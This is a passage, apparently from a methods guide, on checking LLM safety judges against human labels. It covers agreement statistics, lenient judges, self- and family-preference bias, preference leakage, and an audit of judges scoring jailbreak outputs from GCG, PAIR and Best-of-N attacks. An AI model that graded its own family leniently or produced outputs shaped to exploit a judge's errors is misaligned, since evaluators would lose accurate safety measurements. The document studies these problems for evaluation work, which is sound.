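Item variance comes from real differences between responses, and rater variance comes from some raters consistently scoring higher than others. The leftover variance is everything else, including careless mistakes. ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of k raters, so it divides the rater and leftover variance by k. The average can therefore be very reliable even when individual raters are mediocre. If single raters have an ICC of 0.5, the average of nine has an ICC of 0.9. A report should make clear whether its ICC is for single raters or for their average.

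### High correlation and lenient judges

Ordinary (Pearson) correlation is a weaker test than the ICC because it ignores constant differences between raters. Suppose people score four responses 30, 50, 70 and 90 for harm, and a judge scores them 10, 30, 50 and 70. The correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.77 because it counts the judge's scores being 20 points lower as variance between raters. If scores of 60 or more count as harmful, people find two harmful responses and the judge finds only one, even though it ranks all four in the same order as people do.

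Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found a similar pattern with thirteen judges marking trivia answers as correct or incorrect. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled label rates. They had dropped kappa because it adjusts for differences in how often the raters use each label, which are part of what an evaluator wants to detect. Mistral 7B's pi was only 0.66, yet its ranking of nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. Even judges with a pi above 0.80 gave models overall scores up to five points away from the human scores.

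Many of these judges were lenient. Thakur and colleagues modelled each judge as giving the right verdict some of the time and otherwise guessing, and estimated how often it marked an answer "correct" when guessing. The estimate was 87% for Mistral 7B and 99% for Llama 2 70B. The problem does not depend on the judges being old or the task being easy. A lenient judge can still rank models well while scoring all of them too high.

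A judge that scores consistently can still have this problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100. Two judges small enough to run locally, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
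| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average size of error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average error, counting direction | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate. The last two rows imply that about nine-tenths of Llama's total error came from scores that were too high, compared with about three-quarters of Qwen's. Human disagreement cannot explain much of the judges' error, because the nine annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, and the ICC of their average score was 0.996. The two judges also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with the annotators, so a second judge would have been a poor substitute for human labels.

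Tiwari's annotators rated answers for quality, not safety, and much stronger judges are available. The study still shows that repeated runs cannot reveal an error the judge makes every time.

### The direction of errors

A single agreement figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. If the judge's verdicts and the human labels in the running example were swapped, people would call 925 responses harmful and the judge would flag 500, 450 of them correctly. Agreement would still be 94.75% and kappa would still be 0.61, because both formulas treat the two raters alike. But the new judge would miss 475 of the 925 harmful responses and nearly halve the harm rate, reporting 5% instead of 9.25%, whereas the original judge nearly doubled it.

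Sensitivity and specificity distinguish the two cases. The original judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while the swapped one has a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 99%. The swapped judge is much more dangerous for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it misses about half of the harmful items. Neither rate changes just because harmful items become rarer, but both can change if harmful items become harder to recognise.

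*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice between two judges at Meta, tested on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. The kappas and reported rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
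| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Reported violation rate (truth 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Percent agreement and kappa both favour Judge B, which misses almost twice as many violations. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A on the basis of balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Their reason is that a judge shrinks the true difference between two models by a factor of

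J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

as long as its error rates are the same for both models. J is known as Youden's J, and it ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. If one model's violation rate is 10 points higher than another's, Judge A will report a gap of about 6.1 points and Judge B a gap of about 4.9, so A makes real differences easier to see.

In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best, compared with 68% for percent agreement. The simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, so many were far worse than any an evaluator would consider. The advantage may be different among good judges.

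Judge B is better for estimating the violation rate without correction. Its rate is only 3.3 points too high, while A's is more than twice the true rate. A team that reads every flagged response would find 16 more violations with A than with B, but would also read 64 more false alarms. Collot and colleagues accept that balanced accuracy cannot fully describe a judge's errors, and recommend looking at the full table as well.

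### "Substantial" agreement is not a pass mark

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary, and other researchers use different ones. *AdversaBench* (2026), which covers automated attacks on language models, calls 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

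The verbal labels also hide the effect of prevalence. In the running example, the judge's agreement with humans is "almost perfect" when half the items are harmful, "substantial" when 5% are, and only "fair" when 1% are. Despite the "substantial" label at 5%, more than half of the judge's flags are wrong and it reports nearly double the true harm rate. An evaluator who needs a "substantial" result could get one by adding harmful items to the test set.

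A pooled kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Pooled agreement was substantial for Gemini (kappa 0.75) and Qwen (0.68) and moderate for Kimi (0.56). On the seven individual criteria, which include whether a reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi on one criterion to 1.00 for Gemini on another. A clinician would want to know which criterion had the 0.34 before trusting the pooled figure.

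How much agreement is enough depends on how well human raters agree with each other and how the evaluator will use the labels. A later section covers tests for deciding whether agreement is high enough.

### An audit of a judge for agents with memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, audited a judge closely enough to show how these problems combine. They studied whether AI office assistants that answer emails become less safe when they remember earlier ones, for example by revealing one patient's details to another. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, marked each reply safe or unsafe. A person then checked 855 pairs of replies, each containing one written without memory and one with it.

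| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies the judge caught | 79 | 175 |
| Unsafe replies it missed | 4 | 2 |
| Safe replies it wrongly flagged | 35 | 112 |
| Safe replies it cleared | 737 | 566 |
| Percent agreement | 95.4% | 86.7% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Without memory, the judge agreed with the human rater on more than 95% of replies, but 35 of its 114 "unsafe" verdicts (31%) were wrong. With memory, 112 of 287 "unsafe" verdicts (39%) were wrong. Kappa would still count as substantial agreement in both cases.

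The larger problem is that the judge's specificity differed between the two conditions the study compares. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. According to the human labels, memory raised the share of unsafe replies by 11 points, from 9.7% to 20.7%. According to the judge's labels, memory raised it by 20 points, from 13.3% to 33.6%. Both sets of labels support the conclusion that memory made the assistants less safe, but the effect looks nearly twice as large with the judge's labels.

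In about half of the 159 disagreements, the judge had treated normal office work as a violation. In 19% it described information that was not in the reply, and in 16% it treated people's own data as somebody else's. For example, when a student asked about his graduation status, the judge flagged the assistant for telling him. False alarms were most common for confidentiality, where 95 of the judge's 156 flags were wrong. An evaluator can work out what to change in the rubric from causes like these, but not from a kappa of 0.67.

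Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors inflate their violation rates, and call the published figures upper bounds. They also argue that the errors cannot explain their main finding, that violations rise as memory accumulates, because none of the errors' causes depends on how much memory an assistant has. This is plausible, but they report the judge's error rates by dataset and type of violation, not by amount of memory. Since false alarms were almost four times as common with memory as without it, they may also become more common as memory grows. Human labels on replies written with short and long memories would show whether they do.

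### What to report

The report needs at least the full table of counts of judge and human labels, because readers can use it to calculate every statistic for yes-or-no labels, including ones the evaluator did not choose. If the evaluator used the judge's verdicts to decide which items people would label, the report also needs the sampling weights, or readers will calculate the wrong rates.

Sensitivity and specificity should each have a confidence interval. In the audit of memory-equipped assistants, both were 95% without memory, with intervals of roughly 88% to 99% for sensitivity and 94% to 97% for specificity. The sensitivity interval is wider because only 83 of the replies were unsafe. Both intervals are too narrow if many replies answer the same email.

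The report should also give human–human agreement on the same items, which the memory audit lacks because it seems to have had only one annotator. *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026), a biology paper, shows why this matters. Two experts and a judge checked whether a model had correctly described 27 steps in biological pathways. The judge's alpha against the experts' consensus was 0.49 for both the products and the direction of each reaction. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.63 on products but 0.85 on direction, so the judge was much further below the human level on direction. On the inputs to each reaction, the experts reached 0.93 with each other, while the judge reached only 0.41 with one and 0.49 with the other. The experts traced the disagreements over inputs and products to two differences in how strictly they and the judge had read the instructions.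 With only 27 steps, the exact values are uncertain.

To compare judge-human agreement with agreement between humans, evaluators should measure the judge against one rater at a time. In the earlier example, the human raters are each as accurate as the judge and err independently. At 5% prevalence, two of these raters have a kappa of only 0.41 with each other because both make mistakes, while the judge has a kappa of 0.61 against error-free labels. Comparing these two figures would make the judge look better than the humans, although it is no more accurate.

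Finally, the evaluator should repeat the table for every subgroup that could matter, for example by type of harm, language, source of the requests and the model that wrote the response. In the memory audit, agreement on replies written with memory was 86.7% overall, but it was 98.9% on real Enron emails, 87.5% on invented emails from a medical practice and 76.2% on invented emails from a university registrar's office. More than half of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts on the registrar's emails were wrong, compared with about one in ten on the Enron emails.

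## Testing for bias toward model families

A judge often comes from the same developer as one of the models it grades, and it may grade that model more leniently. Family bias is judge error that depends on the developer or lineage of the model that wrote the response. It can make one of two equally safe models look safer than the other.

### Self-preference, family preference, leakage and shared errors

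Early research looked at judges grading their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by the three models and by people. The models tended to choose their own summaries. The proposed mechanism was self-recognition, in which a judge scores a text higher because it recognises the text as its own. Without further training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise them. On one of the two datasets, false author labels reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not prove that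 one causes the other.

A judge may also overrate models from the same developer, which often share its architecture and training data. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet higher scores than the quality of their answers justified. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

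Training data can create a similar link between models from different developers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a judge grades a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other.

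For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral 7B, the leakage score was 23.6%. The score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under the two judges. If that average is 50%, the student wins about 62% of comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 38% when the other model is. The score fell as the link between the judge and the training data weakened:

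| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data-writing model had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage does not seem to depend on judges recognizing their students' answers. When asked to identify those answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing. Yet a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' text carried traces of their teachers. Much of the trace seems to be style and formatting. When Li and colleagues rewrote the answers to remove the style but keep the content, the leakage score for one pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it does not affect every pair of models.

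Two models can also make the same mistakes without either having learned from the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to each model by how often the two gave the same answers, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher marks to more similar models, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

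Judges probably favor similar models because a judge that would give the same wrong answer is unlikely to detect the error. In safety grading, a judge that can't identify a certain chemical procedure as dangerous will clear a response describing it, and a similar model is more likely to write that response. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, including across developers.

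### A higher score may be deserved

A judge that scores its own family higher than other models may be right, because the family may be better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the judge always adds the same bonus to its own answers. If those answers are worse than the others, the bonus hides the difference and the judge looks fair. If they are better, the gap in scores is much larger than the bonus.

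Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Better models preferred their own answers more often, but they were mostly right to. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, its answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen was rarely the one that got the problem wrong. The 86% is more worrying for safety grading, because the judge's job is to catch failures.

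Even that figure may not show favouritism. A judge that could not solve a problem will probably also struggle to grade it, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better, but only 19 percentage points remained after this comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 35.5% to 0.3 points.

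Across 37,448 comparisons, ordinary judging errors explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on a judge from the same family. Some self-preference remained after controlling for judging errors, particularly in larger models, so evaluators still need to test for it. The test has to separate the judge's favouritism from its general difficulty with the task.

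### Comparing errors within each family

The basic test is to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity against human labels separately for each model or family. Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 responses from each of two models, A and B, using a judge made by B's developer, and 5% of each model's responses are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 500 | 500 |
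| Harmful responses the judge flags | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Harmless responses it wrongly flags | 475 (5%) | 190 (2%) |
| Reported harm rate | 9.25% | 6.4% |

Model B looks almost a third safer, but the whole difference comes from the judge's specificity, which is 95% on A and 98% on B. Evaluators cannot tell this from the reported rates alone, because a judge with 95% specificity on both models would report the same 9.25% for A and 6.4% for B if B's true harm rate were about 1.6%.

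Having humans label 100 of B's flagged responses would easily distinguish the two explanations. About 70% of the flagged responses are truly harmful if the judge is lenient towards B, but only about 23% are if B really is safer.

That shortcut would not reveal a judge that misses more of B's harmful responses, because the misses are among the responses it clears. If the judge caught 80% of B's harmful responses instead of 90%, with a specificity of 95% on both models, it would miss twice as many harmful responses from B as from A, but B's reported rate would fall only from 9.25% to 8.75%.

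Testing for these differences reliably requires many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in specificity between 95% and 98%, an evaluator needs nearly 600 harmless responses from each model. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 harmful responses from each. Finding those by random sampling would require labelling about 4,000 responses per model, so evaluators will usually have to use the judge's verdicts to help choose responses and weight the results accordingly.

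A judge can be highly accurate overall and still favor its own responses. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges check responses against lists of yes-or-no criteria, a format close to many safety rubrics. For criteria that a response had failed, they measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. On programming tasks, where software tests determined the right answers, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. On a set of simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges had ratios only slightly above 1, and few of those were statistically significant.

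Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, and found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. This estimate is less certain than the one for code because the reference was a majority vote of five models. The bias was stronger for criteria describing something a response should not do, which is a concern for safety grading because many safety rubrics consist largely of such criteria.

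A judge can have different error rates on A and B without favouring its own family. B's harmless responses may be easier to recognise as harmless, perhaps because B writes more plainly. An evaluator can check by running an unrelated judge on the same responses. If the unrelated judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses from both models, family bias is the better explanation for the original judge's 2% error rate on B. If it also flags 5% for A and 2% for B, the cause is probably B's writing, and changing judges will not help. The reported rates need correcting in both cases.

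### Regression models of judge bias

With many judges and models, pairwise comparisons become hard to keep track of, and a regression can estimate all the effects together. Spiliopoulou and colleagues model each score that a judge gives as

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

Here α is the baseline, δ is how high or low this judge scores overall, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus for its own text at a given level of human-rated quality. The variable "family" is 1 for other models in the judge's family, so λ is the family bonus. The last two terms account for differences between the qualities being scored, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and for random error.

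They fitted this statistical model to 5,364 responses from nine language models, each scored by three trained people and by the same nine models as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses small but significant bonuses. The real difference between these two models' scores was only 0.02, about the size of the bias, so the bias could decide which of them ranked first.

The method depends on good human scores. If the judge's own family writes better answers and people only partly notice, the regression will count some of the real difference in quality as bias. Agreement between the human raters was low by chance-corrected measures (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other families. But they left out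 potentially harmful prompts, so the size of the bias may be different in safety grading.

The UK AI Security Institute's framework, which Dubois and colleagues describe, treats the human expert as another grader. For scores from 1 to 10, the model is

score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model)

φ is an unobserved continuous score, and the cutpoints c divide it into the ten possible marks. This avoids assuming that the step from 5 to 6 means as much as the step from 9 to 10. β₀ is the average, β₁ is how generous each grader is, and β₂ is how highly the graders score each model overall. The interaction term, β₃, is how much higher or lower a particular grader scores a particular model than those three terms predict. A judge shows evidence of family bias if its scores favour its own family's model over another model by more than the human expert's scores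 do.

The framework also handles pass-or-fail grades, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in its summary. In the example of models A and B, an evaluator could fit a yes-or-no version to the harmless responses alone. If an unrelated judge wrongly flags 5% of each model's harmless responses, the interaction for the judge from B's developer is the log-odds of 2% minus the log-odds of 5%, or −3.89 − (−2.94) = −0.95. The odds that this judge wrongly flags a harmless response from B are therefore about 0.39 times what they would be without the bias. Fitting the yes-or-no version again to the harmful responses would test for a difference in sensitivity.

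The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. This helps when labels are scarce and discourages evaluators from reading too much into a small difference. In the institute's demonstration, a human expert and two judges from different families scored answers from one model in each family. The results suggested that the judges favoured their own families, but the ranges partly overlapped, and adding the interaction term improved the statistical model's predictions only slightly. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a firm answer would need more data.

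Other demonstrations, also on simulated data, found that low agreement came mostly from the judges' consistently lower scores and that one judge preferred longer answers. They show how to find such patterns, but not how common the patterns are in real judges.

### A medical study with four judges

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) provides data on both family bias and leniency in safety grading. Afrasyab took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A safe response would mention the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question, while an unsafe one would answer confidently anyway. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50, and the four models then judged all 200 responses. The table shows how many responses each judge approved.

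| Model graded | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own responses, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 was also about 5 points more generous than the others when grading the other three models. Subtracting this general leniency reduces its apparent self-preference from 16 points to 11. Grok approved its own responses 5 points less often than the other judges did, but it was even stricter with the other models, so its adjusted self-preference is about 4 points. The adjusted figure is 11 points for Gemini and −2 for Opus.

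A regression on all the verdicts found a same-developer effect across the four models. To check whether chance could explain it, Afrasyab tried all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models as "their own". The real pairing gave the largest effect, so the p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04. That is the lowest p-value this test can produce with four developers, but it is still only modest evidence. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant.

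The choice of judge also changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it was the only judge, ahead of Grok by one response out of 50. It rated 14% of its own responses as overconfident, but the other three judges rated 30% of them that way, which put it third. When Afrasyab pooled all four judges, leaving out any one of them did not change the order.

To test whether the judges were right, two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The clinicians approved 52% and 70%, and Afrasyab approved 54%. The judges were generally more lenient:

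| Judge | Responses approved | Compared with the stricter clinician | Compared with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four differences from the stricter clinician are statistically significant, but only GPT-5.5 differs significantly from the more lenient one. How lenient the judges look therefore depends a lot on which clinician sets the standard. The two clinicians agreed on 74% of the responses (a kappa of 0.47), and Afrasyab suggests that both may have applied reasonable policies. One may want a model to ask questions before advising, while the other may accept careful advice that mentions uncertainty. An evaluator would have to choose between those policies before calling a judge wrong.

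The study has other weaknesses. Cutting messages in half often produced poor test items. Of the 33 prompts behind the 50 labelled responses, 14 were still answerable, and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks where uncertainty was hardly relevant. On the 28 responses to clinical questions that did lack information, the judges were on average 29 points more lenient than the human majority, compared with 21 points across all 50. Afrasyab decided which prompts belonged in this smaller group, funded the work through a company Afrasyab founded, and added the four-judge analysis only after reviewers' comments.

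The study included only one model per developer, so it cannot separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for text from its model family. The human labels also cover only 12 or 13 responses per model, too few to compare a judge's errors on its own responses with its errors on other models' responses. The result is a good reason to run that comparison on a larger sample, but it does not show how large family bias is in current judges.

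### Changing or adding judges

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than any of the models it grades. This removes self-preference, but shared training data and shared mistakes can still bias the judge toward some of the models. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so an evaluator usually cannot rule out leakage in advance. The new judge therefore needs the same test against human labels, and it may be less accurate overall than the one it replaces.

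When an evaluation covers every major developer, there may be no capable outside judge. One option is to have each judge grade every model except its own developer's. But then each model is graded by a different group of judges, some stricter than others. In the medical study, the judges' overall approval rates ranged from 72% to 84%, so excluding a particular judge could raise or lower a model's score by a few points. A regression that estimates each judge's strictness can adjust for this.

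Mixed panels reduce the influence of any one judge. In a majority vote of five, a judge that favours its own family changes the result only when the other four split evenly. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families showed less self-preference than its members and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less came from family diversity.

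Judges from different families are also far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. The panel was no better than its best member on any of three datasets, apart from a negligible 0.2-point lead on one of them.

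*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. At those values, nine judges from one family would be worth about 1.7 independent votes, and nine from different families about 2.4. Mixing families helps, but the panel is still worth far fewer than nine independent votes. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, so panels can still be worthwhile. For safety grading, though, even a unanimous panel can be wrong, and the voting rule also matters. In the medical study, requiring all four judges to approve a response matched the stricter clinician better than requiring only two approvals, but the sample was too small to establish a general rule.

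A cheaper check is to run a second judge on part of the data. Anthropic did this in a test of even-handedness, with GPT-5 as the second judge on 250 prompts. Such a check can reveal a large bias but can easily miss a smaller one. Suppose the evaluator of models A and B rechecks 250 responses from each. About 238 in each group are harmless, and the original judge would wrongly flag about 12 from A and 5 from B, a gap that could plausibly arise by chance. Comparing the two judges also can't detect mistakes they share. Evaluators can learn more by having people label the responses on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree.

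Changing how the judge works has given less consistent results. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased self-preference. Li and colleagues compared several methods on human-labelled comparisons involving models trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly chose the related model's answer than the other model's. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced this gap only from 17.8 points to 15.6, and paraphrasing the answers slightly increased it. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it the most, to 7.3 points.

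## Testing the judge on unfamiliar outputs and on outputs shaped to please it

A judge can treat every model family alike and still fail after the handoff, because the responses it grades may no longer resemble the ones people labelled. Developers release new models, attackers change their techniques, users write in other languages and policies cover new kinds of harm. Repeated attacks and training also favour whatever outputs the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

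### Why agreement may not carry over

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the mix of responses in the test set. Suppose 80% of the harmless responses in the running example are plain refusals, which the judge clears 99% of the time, and 20% are cautious discussions of a dangerous subject, which it clears 79% of the time. Its overall specificity is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%.

Now suppose a new model refuses less often, so that only 40% of its harmless responses are refusals and 60% are cautious discussions. The judge's specificity falls to 87%, even though its accuracy on each kind of response hasn't changed. On 9,500 harmless responses it makes 1,235 false flags instead of 475, and it reports a harm rate of 16.85% when the true rate is still 5%.

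A judge can also be less accurate on the new responses themselves. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives three reasons: an attack may produce garbled text unlike anything in the judge's training data, a new model may phrase things differently from the models the evaluator tested, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

### The coin-flip audit

That audit, from March 2026, is the largest check of these effects against human labels discussed here. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the HarmBench test set and sent them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks:

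- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, with repeated sampling.
- GCG searches automatically for extra text that makes the model more likely to comply.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but uses a judge's scores to guide it.
- PAIR has a second language model keep rewriting the request.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of the request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful.

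The StrongREJECT judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers did another 4,272, which makes 6,642. People found only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) on a subset of 2,746 responses. Half the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One judge was right on 59% of responses overall and another on 51%. The paper gives the average across judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

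Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's responses but 58% of Gemma 27B's, so no single adjustment for direct prompting would fix both figures.

Moving the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have helped much either. JailJudge's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 for Llama's responses, depending on the attack. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

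These errors change which attack looks strongest. The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In their main illustration, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper plots the corrected rates without stating them as numbers, so the change in order is the most reliable result.

The correction is rough. In the running example it gives 9.25% × 48.6% = 4.5%, slightly below the true 5%, because it removes the false flags but does not add back the 50 misses. It can also overcorrect when an attack draws several flagged responses to the same request. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the flags are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is harmful. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping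 at the first.

### Unanimous but wrong

A panel of judges did not solve the problem. For each response, the researchers measured the judges' agreement as

concordance = 1 − H(p)

where p is the share of judges that call the response harmful and H is the binary entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. Four judges who split three to one have a concordance of 0.19, and a unanimous panel has a concordance of 1. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels.

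The judges often erred on the same responses. When every other judge was wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, far worse than guessing. The researchers released 971 responses that at most one judge got right as a test set called JudgeStressTest. These probably came from the 2,746 balanced responses, in which case they make up 35% of that set. If four judges were each right 55% of the time and erred independently, at most one would be right on only about 24% of responses.

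The researchers also released ReliableBench, which contains only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. Comparisons of attacks will be less noisy on this subset, but an evaluator who uses only these requests will learn little about safety on the other 59.

### What the near-chance result applies to

On the responses the audit tested, safety judges under attack performed little better than chance. Those responses are a small and unusually difficult part of what a judge normally grades.

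The main reason is that StrongREJECT had already filtered out most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would have cleared. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates as the one in the running example, and the two share half their errors. The second judge is right on 94.75% of all 10,000 responses. But it clears only half of the harmless responses that the first judge flagged, and its accuracy on a balanced sample of the flagged responses is about 72%. If the two judges share 90% of their errors, that accuracy falls to about 54%, close to the audit's result. A judge can therefore be near chance on the filtered responses and still be highly accurate overall, although this does not show that these judges are.

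Because the filter also introduces verification bias, the audit cannot estimate any judge's overall sensitivity.

All four judges were specialised classifiers, and at least three of them date from 2024. The researchers excluded proprietary models, partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice and partly because submitting harmful text for judgement often led to account suspensions. The results may not apply to a current general-purpose model given a detailed rubric.

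The human labels measured compliance, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful, as they do under the HarmBench criteria. Even under this standard, the share of harmful responses was low, and a standard based on usable harm would probably have produced fewer than 1,437. Some of the judges' errors may therefore come from applying a different definition of harm.

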